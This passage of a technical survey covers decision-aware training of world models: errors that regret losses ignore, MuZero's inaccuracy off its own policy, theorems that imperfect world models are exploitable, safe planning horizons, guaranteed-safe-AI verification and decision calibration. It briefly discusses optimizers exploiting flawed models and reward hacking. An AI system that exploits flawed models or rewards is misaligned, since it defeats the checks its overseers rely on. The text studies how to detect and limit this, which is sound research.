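As in the cart example, a planner using a straight-line model always chooses an action at one end of the range. The decision-aware slope leads to better choices than the least-squares slope when the range extends less than 1 from zero, and the two do equally well when it extends exactly 1. Over the full range, the decision-aware model predicts a gain of about 1.0 from an action that loses 1.875, which is a clear case of model exploitation. Least squares leads to the best action there, but partly by luck, since it predicts a gain of only 0.525 from that action and its line happens to slope towards the better end.

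Changing the data can move the error in the same way. If the engineers had recorded only actions between −1 and 1, least squares would have given a slope of 0.4. That model ranks the three candidates correctly without a ranking loss, but a planner using it over the full range would also choose 1.5.

This model has only one adjustable number, so improving its fit at one action must worsen its fit at another. A larger model could fit both if its training loss penalizes both errors.

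### Errors that get no training signal

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, worked out which errors a regret loss ignores in a broad class of one-shot problems. The solver picks the decision *z* that minimizes φ(*z*) + ĉᵀ*z* under linear constraints, where φ is a known convex cost and ĉ holds the predicted unit costs. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of φ at the chosen decision. The rows of *J* describe the constraints that bind there, such as a budget that the decision spends in full. If *e* = ĉ − *c* is the prediction error, the gradient of the regret with respect to the prediction is

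$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\mathcal R=P\,e,\qquad P=H^{-1}-H^{-1}J^\top(JH^{-1}J^\top)^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

The gradient of half the squared error is *e*. The matrix *P* rescales *e* by the curvature of φ, then projects it onto the directions in which the decision can change without violating a binding constraint. The rest of the error has no effect on the resulting gradient.

The proof starts from the fact that a small change dĉ in the predicted costs changes the decision by −*P* dĉ. By the chain rule, the regret gradient is therefore −*P*(∇φ + *c*). At the solver's optimum, ∇φ + ĉ + *J*ᵀ*y* = 0, where *y* is the vector of multipliers for the binding constraints, so ∇φ + *c* = −*e* − *J*ᵀ*y*. Because *PJ*ᵀ = 0, the regret gradient is *Pe*.

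Suppose a firm has to send exactly one tonne of goods and can split it among three carriers. Sending *z* tonnes by a carrier with price *c* costs *cz* + *z*²/2. The true prices are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and the model predicts 2.3, 2.2 and 2.4, so the errors are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Here *P* subtracts the average error, 0.2, from each error, which gives a regret gradient of (0.1, −0.1, 0). Once training has removed these differences, the split is optimal and the gradient is zero, but every predicted price is still 0.2 too high.

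Then the firm gets a customer who pays 2.5 per tonne for any amount. The most profitable plan is to ship 1.2 tonnes. Using the model's prices, the firm ships 0.6 tonnes and earns 24% less than it could.

The theorem assumes that φ is strictly curved, that the binding constraints are independent, and that a small change in the predictions doesn't alter which constraints bind. It is therefore a local result. As training changes the predictions, other constraints may bind, and errors that had no effect before can start to have one. The theorem implies only that the loss does nothing to correct the ignored errors while the same constraints bind, not that those errors grow.

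Lee and colleagues smooth linear problems by adding a small quadratic term to the objective so that the theorem applies. Their training method, PEAR, computes the projected error directly instead of differentiating through the solver.

### Changing the constraints after training

To find out how much the ignored errors matter, Lee and colleagues trained models under one set of constraints and tested them under another. In the two linear problems, they fitted linear models to 1,000 examples whose costs or values followed a polynomial of degree 2 to 8. One problem was finding routes on a 5 × 5 grid. They trained the models on trips from the top left corner to the bottom right, then tested them on trips between the other two corners, with the vertical roads reversed. The other was a knapsack problem with 100 items, where the knapsack could hold half the items' total weight in training and between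 30% and 90% of it in the tests.

The table gives regret at degree 8 as a percentage of the best achievable cost or value, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | Original trips | New trips | Knapsack at 50% (as trained) | Knapsack at 30% | Knapsack at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.29 | 4.25 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.76 | 1.98 | 3.07 |
| Perturbation, averaged (PFYL) | 5.2 | 32.3 | 1.06 | 2.66 | 3.31 |
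| Perturbation, one extra solve (DBB) | 14.8 | 31.1 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 4.26 |
| Comparing neighbouring solutions (LAVA) | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.35 | 7.20 | 5.40 |
| Projected error (PEAR) | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 | 1.63 | 1.23 |

Every decision-aware method beat squared error on the original trips, one of them only barely, but squared error beat them all on the new trips. The reversal was just as clear at degree 2, where a linear model is nearly right. There, squared error had a regret of 0.14% on the new trips, compared with 0.32% for PEAR and 9.4% for SPO+.

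The theorem suggests why. Suppose a model overestimates the travel time on every road into a junction by 5 minutes and underestimates it on every road out by 5 minutes. Any route through the junction uses one road in and one road out, so the errors cancel and a regret loss doesn't correct them. If traffic on the vertical roads then reverses, a route that arrives from the left and leaves upwards uses two roads whose times the model overestimates by 5 minutes each, so the planner will avoid that turn unnecessarily.

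Regret on the new trips closely followed prediction error. At degree 2, the three methods with the smallest squared errors (0.00, 0.01 and 0.10) had regrets of 0.14%, 0.32% and 3.6%. The other three had squared errors of 0.31 or more and regrets of at least 9.4%. The order was similar at higher degrees.

The knapsack results are more favourable to decision-aware training. At degree 8, PEAR had the lowest regret at every capacity, although its squared prediction error was the second largest of the six. At lower degrees, SPO+ sometimes beat it at the 30% capacity. A good knapsack solution depends mainly on which items are worth most for their weight, and that order doesn't change with capacity, so what the model learned at one capacity was still useful at another.

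SPO+ transferred less well. For every degree, it beat squared error at 30% capacity but lost to it at 90%. One likely reason is that the hard choices at 50% capacity are between items of middling value, so training at that capacity gave little weight to errors about the least valuable items. At 90%, the planner has to decide which of those items to leave out.

Lee and colleagues also built portfolios from 100 large American companies. They trained the models without short selling (betting that a share will fall) and then allowed it. Without short selling, squared error had the highest regret, 90.8% compared with 85.4% for PEAR, but the results varied too much between runs to separate the methods. When short selling was allowed, squared error had the lowest regret at all four limits they tried. At the loosest limit, its regret was 138%, compared with 153% to 168% for the decision-aware methods.

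The theorem would also predict this. When the rule against negative holdings keeps a portfolio's holding in a company at zero, small errors in that company's predicted return have no effect on the regret gradient, so training doesn't correct them. Allowing short selling removes the rule, and the planner can then trade on those uncorrected predictions.

### Action sequences that MuZero rarely takes

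A planner that improves a policy over time can run into this problem even if the task stays the same, because a better policy takes actions that the old one didn't. The road model that worked for the slow driver but misled the fast one is a small example. MuZero, a game-playing program trained with a value-based loss, allows a larger test.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: cartpole, a lunar-landing game without randomness, and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual reward. For MuZero's own policy, predictions were very accurate over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon approached the 5 or 10 steps used in training. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its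 data.

He et al. then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three tasks and throughout training, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to take.

Many unlikely sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose, so errors there may not matter. He and colleagues therefore also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same program learned later. In cartpole and the lunar lander, the errors were large. Such errors limit planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will do better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

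To measure how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues changed MuZero's search. The search normally relies on a policy prior, a network that favours the actions earlier searches chose most often, and a value network, which estimates what happens after the last step the search examines. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. They then ran the search with and without the policy prior.

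Without the prior, the search failed completely in the lunar lander and Breakout. In cartpole it worked to some extent, but did much worse than the same search with the true rules. With the prior and enough search, planning did better than the prior alone in cartpole and the lunar lander, to a limited extent, but not in Breakout.

A policy prior makes any search more efficient, and here it also seems to steer the search toward sequences on which the model is more accurate. In cartpole, the model's errors were smaller on the sequences explored with the prior than on those explored without it. The prior therefore acts much like a pessimistic penalty. He et al. compared these errors directly only in cartpole and only at one point early in training.

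The study is good evidence that MuZero's model is unreliable away from its own policy. It is weaker evidence against value-based losses, because it includes no model trained to predict observations. Such a model might have failed in the same places, just as the cart's likelihood model failed at speeds the driver never tried. He and colleagues suspect that losses with more detailed targets generalize better when data are scarce, but they leave this to later work.

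### Treatment plans outside the training set

The best evidence that the gains can carry over to plans the loss leaves out comes from Amad and van der Schaar's test on a simulated cancer patient. They trained digital twins on data from five treatment plans, including no treatment, low-dose chemotherapy and an aggressive combination of chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The ranking loss covered only those five. They used the twins to rank 11 other plans. Six were policies saved during a reinforcement learning run, and five were designed by hand, including one that alternates weekly between chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

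| Plans ranked | Regret, likelihood | Regret, with ranking loss | Rank correlation, likelihood | Rank correlation, with ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five in training | 59.6 | 27.0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Eleven new ones | 95.9 | 49.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

On the new plans, the ranking loss cut average regret almost in half. If it had only moved errors to other plans, regret on the new plans should have risen. But the two averages each have a standard error of about 18, so the difference between them is less than twice its standard error. Rank correlation also improved by only 0.10 on the new plans, compared with 0.54 on the five original plans.

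The new plans were not very different from the old ones, either. Four of the five hand-designed plans use doses within the range covered by the training plans. The fifth gives radiotherapy at twice the highest dose in the training plans. The reward, which balances shrinking the tumour against the harm from treatment, also stayed the same. If a twin has learned which changes in the patient matter for that reward, what it learned can still help on a new plan. It would have less of an advantage if doctors started to care about something the reward doesn't measure.

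Amad and van der Schaar tried a more distant set of policies in three of their control tasks. The policies took random actions or repeated a single action, such as full power, and were mostly far worse than those in the training data.

| Task | Regret, likelihood | Regret, with ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Lunar lander | 211.8 | 102.2 |
| Hopper | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Average rank correlation also improved in all three tasks. With only five runs per task, none of these differences in regret is convincing by itself, but all are in the same direction as the cancer results.

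The cubic model got worse outside its candidates because it had a single slope. Amad and van der Schaar's neural networks could more easily improve in one place without getting worse in another, and most of their loss was still the ordinary likelihood loss. In the cancer test, the ranking loss raised one-step squared error by only about 2%. Among the route models, too, those with the smallest prediction errors did best on new trips. Keeping the predictions fairly accurate is therefore probably part of why the gains carry over.

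### Small changes to the inputs

Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested models against small input changes chosen to do the most damage. This matters for planning because an optimizer searches over the action, which is one of a world model's inputs. Farhat trained models with ten decision-focused methods and with plain prediction, on a knapsack problem, a portfolio problem and routes across map images, then chose some input changes to increase the prediction error and others to increase the regret.

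In the knapsack problem, the models made good choices even though their predictions were far from the true values. Those with the lowest regret at the start held up best against changes aimed at the predictions but worst against changes aimed at the decisions. In the other two problems, the predictions were mostly close to the true values, and the models held up fairly well against both kinds of change. On the maps, the method with the largest prediction error was also affected most.

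Farhat concludes that models that lead to good decisions despite poor predictions tend to be more fragile. The evidence for this is limited because the three problems differ in many ways besides prediction accuracy. The changes aimed at decisions also relied on each method's own approximate gradient, so they may have damaged some methods more than others.

### Keeping part of the likelihood loss

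The simplest remedy is to train on both losses at once. Amad and van der Schaar minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{likelihood}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}.$$

They tried values of λ from 0 to 0.75 on their six control tasks. As λ rose, the ranking improved and the one-step predictions got worse. At higher values the ranking improved less and less, and training became unstable as λ approached 1. They recommend a small positive value and used 0.1 in their main experiments.

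Mixing the losses can't make a bad model class safe. In the cubic example, a compromise slope of 0.1 ranks the three candidates correctly with a squared error of 0.41 instead of 1.03. A planner with the full range of actions would still choose 1.5 and lose 1.875. The only improvement is that the model predicts a gain of 0.15 instead of about 1.0.

In linear problems, PEAR adds back some of the error that the projection removes, because the regret gradient alone can be too weak to train on. In the degree-8 knapsack problem, regret was 0.48% with nothing added back, 0.41% when the added part was 5% of the size of the regret gradient, and 0.65% when it was 50%. On the routes, the amount made little consistent difference. Lee and colleagues ran these comparisons under the original constraints, so the results don't show whether adding more would protect a model against new constraints.

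### Limiting the correction

Another approach starts with an accurate model and limits how far decision-aware training can change its predictions. *DFF* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small network to multiply each of its predictions by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The original can therefore be a set of decision trees or a simulator that gradient descent can't adjust.

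If ĉ is the original list of *d* predictions and c̃ the corrected one, the root mean squared error (RMSE) satisfies

$$\text{RMSE}(\tilde c,c)-\text{RMSE}(\hat c,c)\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\|\hat c\|_2.$$

No prediction can move by more than a fraction ε of its size, which bounds how much the error can rise. With ε = 0.2 and predicted travel times of about 10 minutes, for example, the error can rise by at most about 2 minutes. The bound holds for any decision problem and any amount of training data.

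Yang and colleagues tested the method on data from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company that divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The original model, made of decision trees, had a regret of 2.54% and a squared error of 0.45. A neural network trained with SPO+ cut the regret to 2.40% but raised the squared error to 2.04. The limited correction had a regret of 2.39% and a squared error of 0.49. The cities' true responses to subsidies cluster around two values, a pattern that the limited correction preserved, while the SPO+ network's predictions formed a single cluster.

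The regret fell further, from 2.79% to 2.11%, when Yang and colleagues corrected the company's market simulator, and the squared error hardly changed. When they raised the limit above ε = 0.2, the regret improved little more, but the squared error kept rising. A small correction therefore gave most of the benefit in that case.

A tight limit also preserves the original model's mistakes. In the cubic example, least squares wrongly predicts a gain from the action −0.58 and a loss from 0.58. With any ε below 1, these predictions can only be multiplied by positive numbers, which can't change their signs, so the ranking stays wrong.

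### Training for shifted data

Engineers can also prepare a model for situations that differ from the training data. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026), in *3D-Learning*, train a predictor to keep the decision cost low under the worst of many plausible data distributions. They look for that distribution with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that produces new examples by gradually removing noise from random inputs. The training problem is

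$$\min_w\,\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(v,c)\sim P_\theta}\big[f(z^*(h_w(v)),c)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\theta)\le\epsilon.$$

The predictor $h_w$ estimates the costs *c* from the features *v*, the solver chooses the decision *z*\*, and *f* is the true cost of that decision. The diffusion model $P_\theta$ generates examples on which the predictor's estimates lead to decisions with a high true cost. The diffusion model's loss on the real data, *J*(θ), must stay below ε, which keeps the examples realistic.

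Earlier robust methods usually defined the plausible distributions in one of two ways. Some only re-weight outcomes in the training data, so they can't prepare a model for new ones. Others allow new outcomes but are hard to solve, and the usual approximations can make the model too cautious. Wen and colleagues tested their method on deciding how much computing power to reserve for a language model's users. When the pattern of demand changed, it did better than both kinds of robust training, on average and in the worst case.

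This training varies the data but keeps the decision problem the same, so it wouldn't have prepared the route models for trips between new corners. Engineers who expect such changes can include them in training. If half the training trips had run between the other two corners, the errors around a junction would have raised the regret, and training could have corrected them. But with every task they add, more of the model's errors raise the regret, so the model needs more capacity or data, which decision-aware training was supposed to save.

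## What an imperfect model can guarantee to a planner or a safety check

Engineers can plan with a model they know is wrong if they can limit the harm its errors do. A planner compares options, so the model mainly has to rank them correctly. A safety check tests whether a risk is low enough, so the model also has to estimate the size of the risk.

### Policies in the wrong order

Whether an optimizer exploits a model depends on the optimizer as well as the model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes the optimizer out of the definition. Write *J*(π) for the true value of a policy and *Ĵ*(π) for its value in the model. For a given reward and set of policies, the model is exploitable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

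$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi).$$

The cart's original model is exploitable because it ranks speed 5 above speed 2, while in reality speed 2 is better.

The paper's main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy that differs from it only slightly in its action probabilities. Every model is then exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as reality does. (The theorem leaves out the trivial case in which all policies have the same value, in the model or in reality.)

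A model can therefore be exploitable even if it ranks all the individual actions correctly. Suppose a model of the cart is right at every speed except speed 2, where it predicts a 6% risk of a spill instead of zero. Its estimate of speed 2's value is 10.46 instead of 11, which still leaves the five speeds in the right order. But choosing between speeds 1 and 3 by a coin toss is worth 10.55 on average, so the model ranks speed 2 below the coin toss when speed 2 is actually better.

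The proof compares how the true and predicted values respond to a small change in the policy. If a change raises one value and lowers the other, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. Such a change exists wherever the two gradients are nonzero and point in different directions, so avoiding exploitation requires them to point the same way throughout the open set. But because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement extends from a small open set to all policies, which makes the two rankings identical.

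The paper's title slightly overstates the theorem, because an imperfect model can still rank all policies correctly. The four-room maze model did so despite its impossible diagonal moves, because it was value equivalent for every policy.

The paper shows that the wrongly ordered pairs include policies that a planner would consider. Value changes continuously with the policy, so the policies within any fixed distance of the best one, however small, contain an open set. The same holds for nearly deterministic policies. In the cart example, choosing evenly between speeds 2 and 3 is worth 11.05, while taking speed 3 nine times out of ten and speed 1 otherwise is worth 10.99. The model's estimates are 10.78 and 10.99, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

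That mistake loses only 0.06. If two policies are both within 0.2 of the best, picking the worse one loses at most 0.2, so the result about near-optimal policies is less alarming than it sounds. The theorem also doesn't imply that the planner's final choice is wrong, since the planner still chooses speed 3 when it uses the model with the 6% error.

### What remains open for finite lists

The theorem doesn't cover a finite list of policies, such as the five fixed speeds. On a finite list, a model that is not exploitable can differ from reality only over ties, by treating two policies as equal when one is better, or one as better when they are equal. Reward hacking raises a similar question, but there the optimizer exploits a flawed reward instead of a flawed model. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, every finite list allows a useful alternative reward that differs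 from the true one only over ties.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee holds for world models. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 in both states, another earns it in only one state, and the last never earns it. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no model could mislead a planner choosing among them, and none differs from reality even over ties. Which tasks and finite lists of policies do allow such a model is an open question, and the paper suggests that the answer is unlikely to be simple.

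### The safe horizon

Small mistakes in the ranking rarely matter, so the paper also defines a relaxed notion. A model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, reality prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest total variation error over all states and actions. The safe horizon is

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

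The model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies if the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards count, is no longer than *H*.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 steps | 1.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 3.7 steps |
| 0.001 | 32.6 steps | 10.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 32.2 steps |

For a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

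The proof uses the tight version of the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in any policy's value by *B*. Suppose π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model. These two differences add up to more than 2ε. Their sum also equals the error in the value of π plus the error in the value of π′, which is at most 2*B*, so such a pair can exist only if *B* is greater than ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

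Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the same δ, but particular models can do much better than the formula guarantees. The paper gives examples with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, where no value can exceed 10. For one model with a largest error of 0.81, the formula guarantees only that no pair is in the wrong order by more than 8.79. The actual figure was 0.66. For another model, with a largest error of 0.64, the guaranteed limit was 8.52 and the actual figure was 4.35.

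Within the safe horizon, the simulation lemma limits regret to at most 2ε. Regret can exceed ε because the definition ignores pairs whose predicted values are nearly tied. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down. It never breaks down under setting A and has a 2% chance of breaking down at each step under setting B. The model predicts 1% for both, so its largest error is 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, A is worth 11 and B is worth 9.17, but the model values both at 10. The planner may therefore pick B and lose 1.83, which is more than ε (1 here) but within the 2ε limit.

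### The error bound has to hold everywhere

The formula assumes that the largest error δ is known, but likelihood training limits only the average error. A weighted loss limits a weighted average, so it constrains errors even less in situations with low weights. *Sim2Act* (2026), for example, trains a simulator with a second component that raises the weight of errors most likely to change the ranking of actions. This should help the planner choose among the actions it considers during training, but it doesn't limit the error elsewhere.

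Even if a weighted average of squared errors is only 0.0001, a situation with a thousandth of the total weight could have a squared error of 0.1, or an error of about 0.32. If that is the largest error anywhere, the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is less than three steps. A situation with no weight can have an error of any size.

Testing can establish a bound, but it takes many trials. If the model predicts that an action never fails, about 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 1%. A bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials. These numbers are for one action in one state, and the safe horizon requires the bound to hold for every action in every state.

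A bound on the error in the average next value, which supporters of value-aware training can argue is enough, would have to hold for every policy the planner might choose. A loss fitted to a few policies doesn't provide such a bound.

### What a safety check needs

Suppose a model predicts half the true spill risk at every speed, so it predicts 5% at speed 3, where the true risk is 10%. The planner still picks speed 3, so regret is zero and a regret loss would not correct the error. But a safety rule that allows a risk of up to 5% would approve speed 3, and one load in ten would fall off. The route model that led to the right route but gave the wrong arrival time had the same fault.

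A safety check may also depend on facts that never affect the reward. If the reward counts only loads and time, a value-equivalent model of the warehouse can leave out people standing near the bend. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that is sufficient for its task and one that is sufficient for safety. Two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in something the agent must know to act safely.

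Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe how a world model could support a formal safety guarantee. Their framework has three parts:

- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a world model, which predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

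Without a world model, a verifier can check only the system's outputs, such as whether a speed command is below 3, and not their effects. The specification can also go beyond a reward by requiring, for example, that the chance of the cart entering an occupied area before it reaches the dock stays below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues note that reward functions typically can't express properties written in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for such statements about chance and time.

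The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, which means allowing every outcome that can really happen and perhaps some that can't. If a plan is safe under all of these outcomes, it is safe in reality. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the model can list possible behaviours without giving their probabilities, and the verifier has to check the plan against each one.

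A safety check can therefore tolerate overestimates of risk. If the cart's engineers use the highest risks consistent with the log, a check with a limit of 5% approves only speeds 1 and 2. It overestimates the risk at speed 3 but still gives the right answer for all five speeds. The pessimistic methods for fixed logs are designed to err in this direction, whereas a regret loss allows errors in either direction.

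A proof about a model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a plan of *n* steps that a verifier has proved safe in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most δ per step, the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\delta)^n.$$

For 100 steps, this is 99% if δ is 0.0001 but only 37% if δ is 0.01.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they could provide, from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A trained black-box simulator is at level 1. Models fully audited by human experts are at level 3, and those formally verified against the laws of physics are at level 4. On this scale, a neural network like MuZero's is at the low end, regardless of the loss used to train it.

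Critics object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such planning is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. Value-equivalent models weaken this argument. MuZero plans very well at Go with a model that never learned to predict the board, so skill at planning doesn't imply a model that a verifier could use. Their other replies are stronger. The guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model, and any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, even if they are unstated.

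*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error introduced by such a simplification. The full proposal is a research programme that no one has yet demonstrated on a complex system.

### Decision calibration

Between a correct ranking and a correct model of everything lies a weaker requirement, which is that a forecast gives the right average loss for the decisions people make with it. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this decision calibration. Let *p̂*(*X*) be the forecast in situation *X*, and let ℒ be a set of loss functions. For each loss ℓ′ in ℒ, let *a*_ℓ′ be the rule that picks the action with the lowest expected ℓ′ according to the forecast. The forecast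 is decision calibrated for ℒ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat Y,\,a_{\ell'}(\hat p(X)))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Y,\,a_{\ell'}(\hat p(X)))\big]$$

for every ℓ and ℓ′ in ℒ with the same available actions. On the left, the outcome *Ŷ* comes from the forecast, and on the right, *Y* is the real outcome.

Everyone whose loss is in the set then knows their average loss in advance. They also can't do better by switching to a rule designed for another loss in the set, because each rule's true loss equals its forecast loss, and the forecast loss of their own rule is no higher than that of the other rule.

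Suppose a model forecasts a 2% spill risk for half of a warehouse's loads and 8% for the other half, but the true risks are reversed. A spill costs 10, and strapping a load prevents it. If strapping costs 1, it pays only when the risk is above 10%, so the warehouse straps nothing. The model correctly forecasts an average loss of 0.5 per load. If strapping costs 0.5, the warehouse straps the loads with a forecast risk of 8%. The model then forecasts an average loss of 0.35, but the true loss is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.5 from strapping nothing. The forecast is decision calibrated for a strapping cost of 1 alone, but not for a set of costs that includes both 1 and 0.5.

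To repair a forecast, Zhao and colleagues search for the rule assigning forecasts to decisions that reveals the largest average errors. They shift the forecasts assigned to each decision to remove their average error, then repeat the search. In the strapping example, splitting the loads at a forecast of 5% shows that the lower forecasts are 6 points too low and the higher ones 6 points too high, and one round of shifts corrects both.

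The data needed to calibrate a forecast for every possible decision can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by considering only decisions with at most *K* actions. The data needed then grow only polynomially with the number of outcomes, the desired accuracy and *K*. Finding the worst division exactly is still hard, so in practice they replace the search with a smooth version that gradient descent can handle.

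One test of the method used images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. Before recalibration, a hospital choosing whether to treat would generally have had a much higher loss than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the actual and forecast losses almost matched. Across 500 random loss functions with three actions, the forecasts of loss improved clearly, but the decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, the benefit was smaller with 1,000 categories than with 10, and overfitting was worse. The main benefit was therefore a more accurate estimate of the loss, which a safety check needs and a regret loss doesn't provide.

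Later work studies how to measure the remaining error. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) measures it for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes as the most a decision-maker could gain by consistently replacing the actions the forecasts recommend with others, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that a low score means anyone with such payoffs can safely act as if the forecasts were true. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) examines how to estimate calibration error from a sample of forecasts and outcomes.

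Decision calibration has several limits as a guarantee for planning:

- **It holds only on average.** Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use it to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) describes calibration within subgroups as a middle course between average and individual guarantees.
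- **The decision can use only the forecast.** If a planner also uses other information about the situation, the guarantee no longer applies.
- **Most of the theory assumes that the loss is linear in the outcome.** The cost of a robot's position is usually not linear, since being slightly outside a safe area can be much worse than being slightly inside. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) points out that the usual workaround can require exponentially many extra dimensions, and looks for ways to avoid this.
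- **The action doesn't affect the outcome.** A treatment decision doesn't change which disease the patient already has, but the cart's speed does change whether the load falls off. One could treat the results at all five speeds as a single outcome, but the log records only one of them for each pass.

The last limit matters most for world models because a planner chooses which situations the model has to predict. A forecast calibrated on the driver's passes may therefore not be calibrated on the passes the planner chooses.

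### Testing a model for its intended use

Without a proof, engineers can test the model in the way they plan to use it. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* sorts existing tests into eight levels, from L0 to L7. The lowest four check the model's output, for example whether a video looks real, matches a recording, follows an instruction or obeys basic physics. L4 tests whether the prediction changes correctly when the action changes. The top three test whether the model predicts rewards and outcomes, ranks fixed policies correctly, and leads to better decisions when an optimizer uses it.

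The paper recommends that researchers state the tasks, policies, actions, planning horizon and purpose a model is meant for, since no single score suits every use. They should test the model on policies that differ from those in the training data, including ones optimized against it. The paper also proposes pass-or-fail tests for the effects of actions, outcome prediction and policy ranking, so that a model can't make up for failing them by producing attractive video. Many of the recent papers it surveyed on evaluating robot policies reported how well a model ranked a fixed set of policies, but researchers rarely tested what happens when an optimizer searches the model for errors.

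For that test, the paper proposes the exploitability gap, which is the return the model predicts for the optimized policy minus the return the policy actually earns. The cart models show why this gap should be reported alongside regret and the risk itself.

| Cart model | Chosen speed | Regret | Exploitability gap | Predicted spill risk | True spill risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the log by likelihood | 5 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.5% | 90% |
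| Straight line with a slope of 0.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Half the true risk at every speed | 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 5% | 10% |
| Correct except for a 6% risk at speed 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

The gap shows that the first model is flawed but doesn't reveal the second model's regret, because the second model correctly predicts the result of the poor choice it leads to. The third model has no regret and a small gap, yet a safety check with a 5% limit would give the wrong result if it relied on that model. The last model is exploitable according to the theorem, but it does no harm when the cart chooses among fixed speeds.

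These tests take more work than measuring prediction error. Comparing two actions fairly requires starting both from the same state, which is easy in a simulator but difficult on a real robot. A result at the top level depends on the optimizer and the reward as well as the model, so the paper suggests reporting it together with results from the levels just below. Because a low average gap can hide a rare disaster, the paper also recommends worst-case tests and counts of broken safety constraints wherever safety is critical.
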